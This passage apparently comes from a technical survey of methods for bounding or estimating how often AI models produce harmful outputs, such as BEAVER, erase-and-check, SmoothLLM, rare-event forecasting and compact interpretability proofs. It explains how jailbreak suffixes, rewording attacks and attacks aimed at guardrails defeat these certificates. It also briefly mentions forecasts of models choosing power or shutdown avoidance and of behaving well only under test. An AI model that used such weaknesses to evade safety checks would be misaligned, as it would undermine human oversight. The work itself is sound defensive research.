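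The checking time depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they must form one block anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT takes 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker may scatter them, the defender has to try every combination, and the average time rises from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. A prompt of 20 tokens has about 60,000 versions with up to six tokens erased, and a prompt of 100 tokens has 1.27 billion. Checking a random 30% of the versions still caught over 90% of attacks of one known type with the adversarial string at the end of the prompt, but it gives no guarantee.

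SmoothLLM is closer to the original idea of smoothing. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the language model on each and takes a majority vote on whether the attack worked. If each copy independently has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, at least half of ten copies will defeat it 99.4% of the time. The formal certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed.

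*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds, because in tests the success rate of attacks declined gradually instead of dropping to zero. The paper instead assumes only that attacks fail with at least a certain probability, estimated from known attacks. The resulting bound is more realistic, but a new kind of attack could violate it. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) extends the theory to smoothing defences in general and adds a step that repairs each prompt after it has been disrupted.

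Erase-and-check assumes that the attacker has left the original request intact, though not that attacks are fragile. The audit *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that the guarantee fails for jailbreaks that reword the whole request, because erasing parts of the prompt then cannot recover a plainly harmful request for the filter to detect.

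## Language models: bounds on the probability of a harmful answer

Erase-and-check can guarantee that a filter catches certain disguised requests, but it doesn't show how a language model answers the requests that get through. The verifiers from the annual competition can't show this either, since even the best of them struggled with transformers of at most 76,000 parameters. The smallest language model used to test BEAVER, a verifier for language models, has 4 billion parameters.

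Size is not the only obstacle to verifying language models. Unlike an image classifier, which runs once and always gives the same output for a given input, a language model runs once for every token. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random, and the model runs again on the longer text. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing verifiers cannot handle this combination of random choices and repeated runs. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) adds that bounds computed neuron by neuron become too loose in large models, and that companies keep the parameters of their best models secret.

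The property has to change as well. A language model gives almost every token a probability above zero, so almost any answer, however harmful, has some chance of appearing. "The model never gives a harmful answer" is therefore false in nearly all cases, and the useful question is how probable a harmful answer is. To make that precise, one fixes a prompt and an oracle that judges each finished answer. The probability of one answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the probability of a safe answer is the sum over all answers that the oracle accepts:

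$$P=\sum_{\text{accepted answers}}\ \prod_{i} \Pr(t_i \mid \text{prompt},\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁶⁶ answers of 32 tokens, so nobody can compute this sum directly. But most of the probability may lie in a small number of answers, and a verifier can bound P by adding up their probabilities.

### Branch and bound on a tree of answers

BEAVER first appeared in December 2025, and its developers published a much revised version in November 2026. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token:

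1. Start with the empty answer, which has probability 1.
2. Take the most probable unresolved branch.
3. If the answer on that branch is unfinished, run the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens, and add a branch for each.
4. If the answer is finished, ask the oracle whether it violates the property.
5. Stop if no unresolved branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or if the budget of model runs is used up. Otherwise return to step 2.

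The ends of all the branches form the frontier, and their probabilities always add up to 1. P is therefore at least the total probability of the answers accepted so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the answers rejected so far. Both bounds are valid after every step, so the user can stop at any time.

Suppose the prompt is "Is it safe to mix bleach and ammonia?" and an oracle rejects any affirmative answer. Suppose also that the model's first word is "No" with probability 0.65, "Never" with probability 0.27 and "Yes" with probability 0.08, and that it usually stops after that word.

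| Step | Branch taken | Probability | What happens | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty answer | 1.00 | Run the model | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "No", unfinished | 0.65 | Run the model | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "No", finished | 0.63 | Accepted | 0.63 | 1 |
| 4 | "Never", unfinished | 0.27 | Run the model | 0.63 | 1 |
| 5 | "Never", finished | 0.25 | Accepted | 0.88 | 1 |
| 6 | "Yes", unfinished | 0.08 | Run the model | 0.88 | 1 |
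| 7 | "Yes", finished | 0.07 | Rejected | 0.88 | 0.93 |

After four runs of the model, longer answers such as "No, because..." remain unresolved, with a total probability of 0.05. Another relaxation bounds P by treating these answers as either all violating the property, which gives a lower bound of 0.88, or all safe, which gives an upper bound of 0.93.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt safe if P is at least 0.9 and risky if P is lower. The prompt in the example cannot yet be classified because 0.9 lies between the bounds.

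Expanding the most probable unfinished answer first is the fastest way to reach a given tolerance ε. An answer can only become less probable as it gets longer, so any verifier has to expand every unfinished answer with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands no others. At any given length, fewer than 1/ε unfinished answers can have a probability above ε, so with ε = 0.001 and a limit of 32 tokens, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000 runs.

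The fastest way to reach the tolerance may not be the best way to classify prompts. On one coding task, a rule that favoured branches where violations had already been found used 30% more runs but certified 73 prompts safe instead of 54.

### What BEAVER certified

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. Each task had 300 prompts, made by combining an ordinary test request with instructions that push the model to misbehave:

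- **Privacy.** The model completes a list of email addresses. The oracle rejects any answer that contains one of 3,294 real addresses from the archive of the bankrupt energy company Enron. Answers have at most 16 tokens.
- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program. The oracle is a set of rules that detect common security mistakes. Answers have at most 32 tokens, or roughly two lines of code.
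- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence chosen to provoke toxic language. The oracle is Detoxify, a small classifier. Answers again have at most 32 tokens, which is about 25 English words.

The table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER certified as risky and as safe, and how many it left open.

| Model | Privacy (risky / safe / open) | Insecure code (risky / safe / open) | Toxicity (risky / safe / open) |
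|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Across all models and tasks, BEAVER certified 1,073 of 4,500 prompts (24%) as safe, and 641 of those came from the privacy task, where answers are very short. The "safe" label is lenient, since a prompt can qualify even if the model violates the property one time in ten.

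The number of runs depends more on how varied the answers are than on the model's size. On toxicity, BEAVER needed 560 runs per prompt for the 4-billion-parameter model and 511 for the 70-billion one. A prompt took about two minutes on the two tasks with longer answers. Lowering the tolerance ε settles more prompts but takes many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, going from ε = 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the number of prompts certified safe from 24 to 93 and the number of runs from 219 to 6,126.

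Most open prompts remain open because the model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Operators usually make a model's output less varied by excluding improbable tokens and favouring probable ones. When Wadhwa and colleagues verified Qwen3-4B on insecure code with typical settings for this, only 9 prompts remained open and the number certified safe rose from 53 to 189. But anyone who downloads the model can change these settings, and the certificate then no longer applies.

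### How much better than sampling?

Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws answers at random and adds up the exact probabilities of the different answers drawn. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts as risky, with less than a quarter as many runs. On insecure code, it certified only 1.2 times as many prompts as risky. On privacy, the two verifiers gave almost identical results, though the sampler needed 13 times as many runs.

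We can infer little about ordinary sampling from the factor of 7.6, because the sampling verifier can't use the frequency of violations. If it draws a hundred answers, all different and all toxic, and each has a probability of one in a million, it proves only that the probability of a toxic answer is at least 0.0001. A tester who counted the toxic answers would conclude that nearly all of the model's answers are toxic.

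At a threshold of 10%, counting violations in sampled answers can take few runs. On average, at least 68% of Gemma-3-12B's probability in the toxicity task went to toxic answers. If a prompt's true rate is 10% or less, the chance that seven or more of ten sampled answers are toxic is at most about 1 in 110,000. Ten answers take at most 320 runs, while BEAVER averaged 595 on these prompts. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, 29 answers without a violation are enough, and they take at most 928 runs. Counting would probably let a tester settle many of the prompts that BEAVER left undecided.

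BEAVER's advantage is that its bounds don't depend on luck. Even so, two runs with identical settings classified 3 to 6 of 300 prompts differently, because the software that runs the model returned slightly different probabilities each time. The proof assumes the probabilities are exact, so prompts near the threshold have the same rounding problem as borderline images.

### Why a lower bound on harm can't show safety

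Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree for harmful answers instead of probable ones. Before the search, they collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt from an unrestricted model. They run the tested model on both sets, average its internal activations for each, and take the difference between the averages as a direction that indicates harm. At each step, the search picks the branch that scores highest on a combination of its probability and how closely the model's activations point in that direction. Whenever the oracle flags an answer, even an unfinished one, the search adds that branch's probability to a running total.

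The total is a proven lower bound on the probability of harm, because it includes only answers that the oracle flagged, each with its exact probability. The direction is only a heuristic, but a bad direction weakens the bound without making it false.

The experiment covered four prompts with ten settings each and allowed 1,000 tokens per setting. The search gave a positive lower bound in 38 of the 40 settings, while ordinary sampling gave zero in all of them. The positive bounds ranged from about 10⁻³⁴ to 1.34 × 10⁻⁶. The smallest are too close to zero to matter in practice. The largest is more worrying, since it would mean at least 1,340 harmful answers on average if a billion people sent that prompt.

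No lower bound can establish safety, because it leaves out the answers that the search never reached. If the search finds no harmful answers, the lower bound is zero, which is true of every model. In the setting with the highest lower bound, sampling gave an upper limit of 10% with 95% confidence, so the true probability could be anywhere between the two, a range that spans a factor of about 75,000. An upper bound on harm requires finding enough probability in answers known to be harmless, and a search for harmful answers uses its budget on other answers.

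Wadhwa and colleagues reimplemented this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task with the budget that BEAVER had used.

| Task and model | Certified risky by BEAVER | Certified risky by the harm search | Certified safe by BEAVER | Certified safe by the harm search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Qwen3-4B | 19 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| Insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 8 | 6 | 22 | 0 |
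| Toxicity, Gemma-3-12B | 47 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The comparison suits BEAVER because a prompt counts as risky here if it has more than a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, and harm that common usually appears in probable answers. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for far rarer harms.

### From one prompt to many

A certificate for one prompt is of limited use because people can phrase a request in countless ways. Researchers therefore usually define a distribution of prompts, draw some at random and apply the Clopper-Pearson bound to the results. Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts per task as such a sample. With 95% confidence, at least 90% of the toxicity prompts in their distribution are risky for Gemma-3-12B, and at least 42% of the privacy prompts are risky for each of the five models.

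Prompts that BEAVER cannot certify as either risky or safe greatly weaken the upper bound on the share of risky prompts. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, BEAVER certified 54 prompts as risky and left another 158 undecided, so the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 58%.

Chaudhary and colleagues designed Lumos, a programming language for describing distributions of prompts. The user supplies a graph whose nodes are concepts or questions, with edges between related ones. A Lumos program picks a random part of the graph, turns it into a prompt with a template, and repeats this independently so that the statistics are valid. For a conversation with several turns, the nodes are questions, asked in the order of a random path through the graph. Other tools can convert the prompts into images. In one test, the image-reading model Qwen-VL gave wrong or unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the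 time in scenes with a right turn in the rain.

Lumos, which includes an earlier version of BEAVER, showed that Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters has at least a 24% chance of revealing a private email address under adversarial prompts. In newer tests by Wadhwa and colleagues, a model of the same family and size did so about 48% of the time on average. The two results are compatible, but they show how much such a number depends on the choice of prompts.

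### Certifying a model together with its filter

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) changes the system before certifying it, much as randomized smoothing does. A second model, the guardrail, checks the answer so far after each claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the guardrail rejects the claim as unsafe, the language model goes back to the end of the previous claim and tries again. The basic form of this procedure provably gives the same answers as the original model with all rejected answers removed, provided that one rejected claim always makes the whole answer unacceptable.

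They then measure the average risk on N test prompts and compute an upper limit on the true average. One of their two formulas gives the limit r that solves

$$\hat r \ln\frac{\hat r}{r} + (1-\hat r)\ln\frac{1-\hat r}{1-r} = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

where r̂ is the measured average and 1 − δ is the confidence. If r̂ = 0, this reduces to the formula for zero failures from the opening section. If 500 prompts have an average risk of 5%, the limit is about 7.8% with 95% confidence. The theorem as printed appears to limit the risk of every single answer, but the inequalities behind it limit only the average.

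In tests with Llama models of two sizes, every setting that Kang and colleagues had certified for an average risk of 10% stayed below that level. With the guardrail, an answer took about seven seconds, or under five when the guardrail stored its earlier computations. Generating ten answers and keeping the safest took over 40 seconds.

Two features of the set-up weaken the result. The guardrail's own score defines the risk, so a harmful answer that the guardrail fails to detect counts as safe. Kang and colleagues also included adversarial text in the prompts but optimised it only against the language model. An attacker who also targets the guardrail may do much better, as the defences that failed under adaptive attack showed.

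### Estimating harms too rare to certify

These upper bounds are all far above the rates that matter for a widely used model. A one-in-a-million harm happens about a thousand times in a billion answers, but in the toxicity task BEAVER left more than 20% of the probability unresolved on average for every model. For rare harms, researchers have so far relied on estimates without guarantees.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often a model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and drew random prompts from eight simple distributions. They picked tokens with true rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured these rates with 4.3 billion runs and allowed each estimation method only 65,536.

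The better methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a different distribution q that makes the rare token more likely and corrects for this afterwards:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right]$$

A prompt that is a thousand times as likely under the sampling distribution q as under the original distribution p gets a weight of one thousandth in the estimate. To find a good q, Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients, as a jailbreak search does.

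Wu and Hilton's main alternative to importance sampling splits the model's internal activations on each sampled prompt into two parts, combines every first part with every second part, and counts how many of the roughly four billion combinations would produce the token. It doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the token, so it might work even when search can't find one. It was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than plain sampling. Their example of a case where search fails is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

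The methods were less reliable than their published scores suggest. Importance sampling often found no triggering prompt for the rarest tokens and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, so before scoring they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. They also found that combining activations tends to give estimates that are too high, because the two parts aren't actually independent.

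Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of nine successive stages has a probability of 0.1 given the one before, the whole chain has a one-in-a-billion probability, yet each stage is common enough to sample. Their method was usually more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted far more, as they might in a safety audit, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu used the same kind of small transformer, so these techniques remain untested on models that people use.

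Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied full-sized models from Anthropic in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) often shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, so they fitted this pattern to the ten worst queries in a small test and extended it to larger n.

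For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ or more, and one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴ or more. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast applies the same factor at each further tenfold step, giving 10^−2.67, or about 1 in 470, for one query in 10,000 and 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, for one in 100,000. A tester who had seen no elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000 would therefore have reason to expect a much more effective query among 100,000.

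Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all their settings, including test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

The average error over these settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of all harmful answers takes many samples per query. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would elicit a harmful answer more than half the time.

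### Long answers

Real answers often run to hundreds of tokens. Suppose that at every step a model has a 90% chance of choosing the most probable token. Its most probable 32-token answer then has a probability of 3.4%, but after 66 tokens the probability of even the most probable text falls below BEAVER's tolerance of 0.001. If the model never ends an answer before then, BEAVER reaches no finished answer, and its lower bound on the probability of a safe answer stays at zero.

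BEAVER could still show that such a prompt is risky, because some oracles can reject an answer after its first few words, whereas accepting an answer as safe requires seeing all of it. So as answers get longer, BEAVER loses the ability to prove that a prompt is safe sooner than the ability to prove that it is risky. With the 32-token limit, BEAVER treats an answer as finished after 32 tokens and doesn't count any harm that might come later.

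Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are an extreme case. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and verified only the short answer that followed each chain, not the reasoning itself. In the toxicity task, 301 of the chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking ended in a decision to refuse. BEAVER certified only one of the resulting answers as safe, mainly because a refusal can be worded in so many ways.

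On insecure code, the same model drafted code that passed the oracle in 164 reasoning chains, but BEAVER certified the final answer as risky after 80 of them. Checking the reasoning alone would have missed those 80. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft had passed only because it stopped before the dangerous line.

### When the oracle is wrong

Every bound in this section is on the probability that the oracle flags an answer. In three of Nazeri and colleagues' four experiments, the oracle flagged any answer containing at least one of three keywords. Some of the flagged answers began with a warning that the act was illegal and then gave only general information. The lower bounds proven in these experiments are therefore on the probability that a keyword appears, which could be higher than the probability that an answer would actually help a criminal.

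Errors in both directions matter more as the harm gets rarer. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the oracle misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will flag 6.5% of all answers, and about three quarters of those flags will be false alarms. With this oracle, even a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one 5% of the time.

If the same oracle works as a guardrail that rejects every answer it flags, about 0.43% of the answers that get through are harmful, but measured by the same oracle, the rate would be zero. Certifying a system with the model that filters it, as Kang and colleagues do, can therefore give too favourable a result.

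Wadhwa and colleagues checked how much their toxicity results depend on the score at which Detoxify calls a text toxic. In an earlier set of 318 prompts, raising this cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 243 to 201, while the number for another model stayed at zero. This check doesn't show whether Detoxify is right, which would require people to label a sample of answers. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that benchmarks and red-teaming also depend on oracles such as Detoxify. But a proven bound may inspire more confidence than a benchmark score, even though the proof does not make the oracle more accurate.

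### New prompts and agents

The statistical certificates cover only prompts drawn from the stated distribution. The toxicity distribution contains 5,000 prompts, built from 50 requests, ten personas and 20 extra instructions, and the privacy distribution uses a single persona. Neither includes newly invented jailbreaks. Jones and colleagues studied only the effect of increasing the number of queries. They did not study attackers who change their approach in response to the model, as the red-teaming results suggest determined attackers will.

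These bounds are harder to compute for agents that use tools. An agent's next step may depend on the result of a web search or a program, and the model assigns no probability to what a website will return. A tree of possible actions would also need branches for these results, and someone would have to estimate their probabilities.

The oracle also has to judge the effects of an action, which may not be visible in the text. Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate BEAVER with a toy model that writes computer commands and an oracle that rejects three dangerous strings, including the standard command for deleting files. A command that deletes files another way would pass. Even a correct list would not be enough, since deleting a folder may be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another.

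Existing work covers only parts of this problem. Chaudhary and colleagues mention earlier certificates for whether an agent selects the right tool. Jones and colleagues forecast how often a model would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down, using questions that offered two possible actions. They acknowledge that a model's choice between two actions might not match its behaviour in a more open situation.

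## A small transformer: shorter proofs give weaker bounds

BEAVER uses only the probabilities that a language model gives to each token, not information about how the model computes them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained network's weights to try to find the algorithm it carries out. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding makes proofs about a network shorter.

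The researchers chose a task small enough to check every possible input. The model receives K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It is a transformer with about 8,300 parameters, one layer and one attention head, and it has none of the ReLU-style layers found in language models. For K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting weights, and on average these models got 99.92% of all inputs right.

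The property to prove is a lower bound on the share of all inputs that the model answers correctly. A proof here can be useful even if it leaves some failures possible, whereas the verifiers in earlier sections had to rule out every failure. A bound of 0% is useless because it holds for every model.

For each proof strategy, Gross and colleagues prove by hand that a calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this design. A computer then runs the calculation on one model's weights. If the team has misunderstood how the model works, the resulting bound will be too low but still true. They measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

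The longest proof, brute force, runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the input multiplies the number of inputs by 64. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

### How the model finds the largest number

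The attention head gives each input number tᵢ a score sᵢ and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The model's score for a possible answer a is then

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\,V(t_i,a)+D(t_K,a)$$

The output circuit V determines how much the score of answer a rises when the model attends to the number tᵢ. The direct path D bypasses attention and adds a contribution from the final number, t_K.

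The trained models attend to the largest number and copy it. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so for the input (50, 31, 12, 20), nearly all the attention goes to the 50. The output circuit mostly copies, since attention to 50 raises the score of the answer "50" by about 22 relative to the average for the other answers. The direct path and the order of the numbers matter little.

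Near ties are harder to certify. If the input is one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets only 53% of the attention. With average values for the output circuit, "50" then beats "49" by about 1.5, which is less than the typical size of the direct path's contributions (2.5). A proof that assumes the worst about the direct path may therefore have to count the model's answer on this input as wrong.

### Checking many inputs at once

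To find out whether the right answer m beats a wrong answer a, one can multiply the difference between their scores by the sum of all the e^{sⱼ}, which is positive and so does not change the sign. The result is a sum with one term for each input number:

$$\sum_i e^{s_i}\left[V(t_i,m)-V(t_i,a)+D(t_K,m)-D(t_K,a)\right]$$

If we ignore the small effect of order, the sum for (50, 31, 12, 20) is the average of the sums for (50, 31, 31, 20) and (50, 12, 12, 20). If the model gets both of those right, it must also get the mixed input right. So the proof only has to check inputs made up of the largest number, the final number and copies of one other number. There are at most 64³ = 262,144 such combinations, which is why Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. The proof accounts for order by assuming the least favourable arrangement.

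The cubic proof gives a somewhat looser bound because the rule works in only one direction. If the model fails on (50, 49, 49, 20), the proof must also count (50, 49, 12, 20) as wrong, even though the model may well get it right.

Sub-cubic proofs do not check every combination of three numbers. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume that each has the least favourable output values in the group. This usually weakens the bound only a little because small numbers get little attention, but one number with bad output values can make the proof too pessimistic about the whole group. These proofs also assume the worst possible final number for the direct path, instead of pairing each final number with each largest number.

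Adding separate worst cases can give a very pessimistic bound, as with interval arithmetic in the opening section. Suppose f is 0 when y = 1 and 10 when y = 2, while g averages 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and can vary by 1 either way for other reasons. The true minimum of f + g is 9, but the separate minimums add up to −1. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of g for each y into f. The new f is 10 in both cases and the rest of g is at least −1, so the bound is 9.

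### Cost against tightness

The team tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models and on another 604 models with other input lengths or ranges of numbers. The table shows average results for brute force, the cubic proof, and a sub-cubic proof with and without the averaging trick.

| Proof | Operations, K = 4 | Proven accuracy, K = 4 | Operations, K = 20 | Proven accuracy, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
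| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Too long to run |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
| Sub-cubic without the trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |

For K = 4, the cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The gap looks larger in terms of errors, because the models get about 0.08% of inputs wrong, while the cubic proof allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, almost 60 times as high.

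For this property, random testing gives a tighter bound. A sample of 10,000 inputs would typically contain about eight errors, and the binomial formula would put the accuracy at 99.85% or more with 95% confidence. The cubic proof's bound, however, is certain. Gross and colleagues mainly value compact proofs as a measure of how well someone understands a model, since a better explanation should allow a tighter bound with the same amount of computation. Their results support this. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that attention depends only on the number attended to, and these proofs gave tighter bounds for models in which the assumption was closer to the truth.

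### Small errors that add up

An explanation of a network leaves out small effects that look like noise. A proof has to account for them, so it must assume they combine in the most harmful way. If 10,000 errors of 0.01 have random signs, they mostly cancel and their sum is typically around 1, but in the worst case they all have the same sign and the sum is 100.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a single layer. The attention scores form a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, and one simple pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, describes it well. But the model computes the table by multiplying four matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the parts left out combine, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. Multiplying out the matrices avoided this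 but made the proof longer. The team suspects that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up.

Larger models have more layers in which errors can grow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes how a proof would have to track them, using a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. If εₗ is the bound on the description's error at layer l, then

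$$\varepsilon_l \le L_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l$$

where Lₗ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the most by which it can magnify an error, and δₗ is the new error at that layer. If every layer could double an error and added 0.01 of its own, the bound would be about 10 after 10 layers and over 10 million after 30.

### Proofs for other networks

Later compact proofs have covered new types of network, most of them still small. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies models that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. Its explanation of these models gave tighter bounds from shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies models that add numbers modulo a fixed number. It extends the approach to a ReLU layer that earlier explanations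 of these models had left as a black box.

In all this work, someone had to write a new proof for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general recipe that turns any crosscoder into a proof. It tests the recipe on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes children's stories. The recipe gave informative bounds within a single ReLU-style layer, but for the whole model the errors were so large that the bound was worthless.

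One reason is that the recipe credits each neuron's activity to its single strongest feature and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, that feature accounts for only 30% of the total on average. A penalty during training raised its share to 80% and made the crosscoder's description about 20% less accurate, but still did not yield the bound for the whole model.

### Estimating instead of proving

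The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, concluded that proofs are unworkable for large networks in the long run. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, released alongside their paper, argues that the difficulty lies in proving a lack of structure. For example, one would expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros because nothing suggests otherwise, but mathematicians considered a proof out of reach.

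ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, which assumes that parts of a system are unrelated until someone points out a connection. ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. If we know only that the last gate is an OR, we estimate that the output is TRUE 75% of the time. Noticing a pattern in the circuit's NOT gates raises the estimate to 78%. If we then notice that one half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other, the estimate becomes 100%, because the OR of the two halves is always TRUE.

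The weakness of this approach is that its estimates can be wrong. In the example, stopping at the second step gives an estimate that the circuit outputs FALSE 22% of the time, when it never does. Unlike a valid lower bound on accuracy, an estimate can just as easily be too optimistic.

ARC produced a heuristic argument for the model that finds the largest number. The argument roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did.

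In 2025 ARC set itself a more measurable goal, which its *Competing with sampling* calls the matching sampling principle. The principle is a conjecture that, with a suitable explanation of a network's structure, an estimator can always do at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator must never extrapolate from inputs it has tried to those it hasn't. If its estimate of the average output is 0 and it then finds an output of 1 on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, it may raise the estimate only to 100/2ⁿ. This rule is meant to keep a model from gaining trust by behaving well only during tests.

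Structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes a few million samples, while seeing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions were not independent and always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

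### Better than sampling on random networks

By late 2025 ARC had methods that competed with sampling on several problems with random structure, including estimating the probability that a random point satisfies a list of random linear conditions. The most developed result is for ReLU networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates such a network's average output when its inputs are normally distributed.

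If a single ReLU's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling with a typical error of 0.001 would take about 340,000 runs. In a wide network, each neuron's input is a sum over many other neurons, so it is close to normally distributed. The method calculates each layer's means and correlations from those of the layer before, along with corrections called cumulants for departures from the normal distribution.

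Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their method reduces the number of operations relative to sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU. It bounds the average error over random weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be poor.

Experiments compared the method with sampling on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, using the same number of operations for each. The method's mean squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight, the most elaborate version of the method did worse than sampling. These comparisons don't measure running time, most of which the current program spends on a small share of the operations.

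The advantage was greatest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of including such an event.

### Trained networks are harder

Training puts structure into the weights, and these methods can't yet use it. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For a network with 10 parameters and lists of two numbers, ARC used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000. For a network with 32 parameters and lists of three, ARC's analysis roughly matched sampling.

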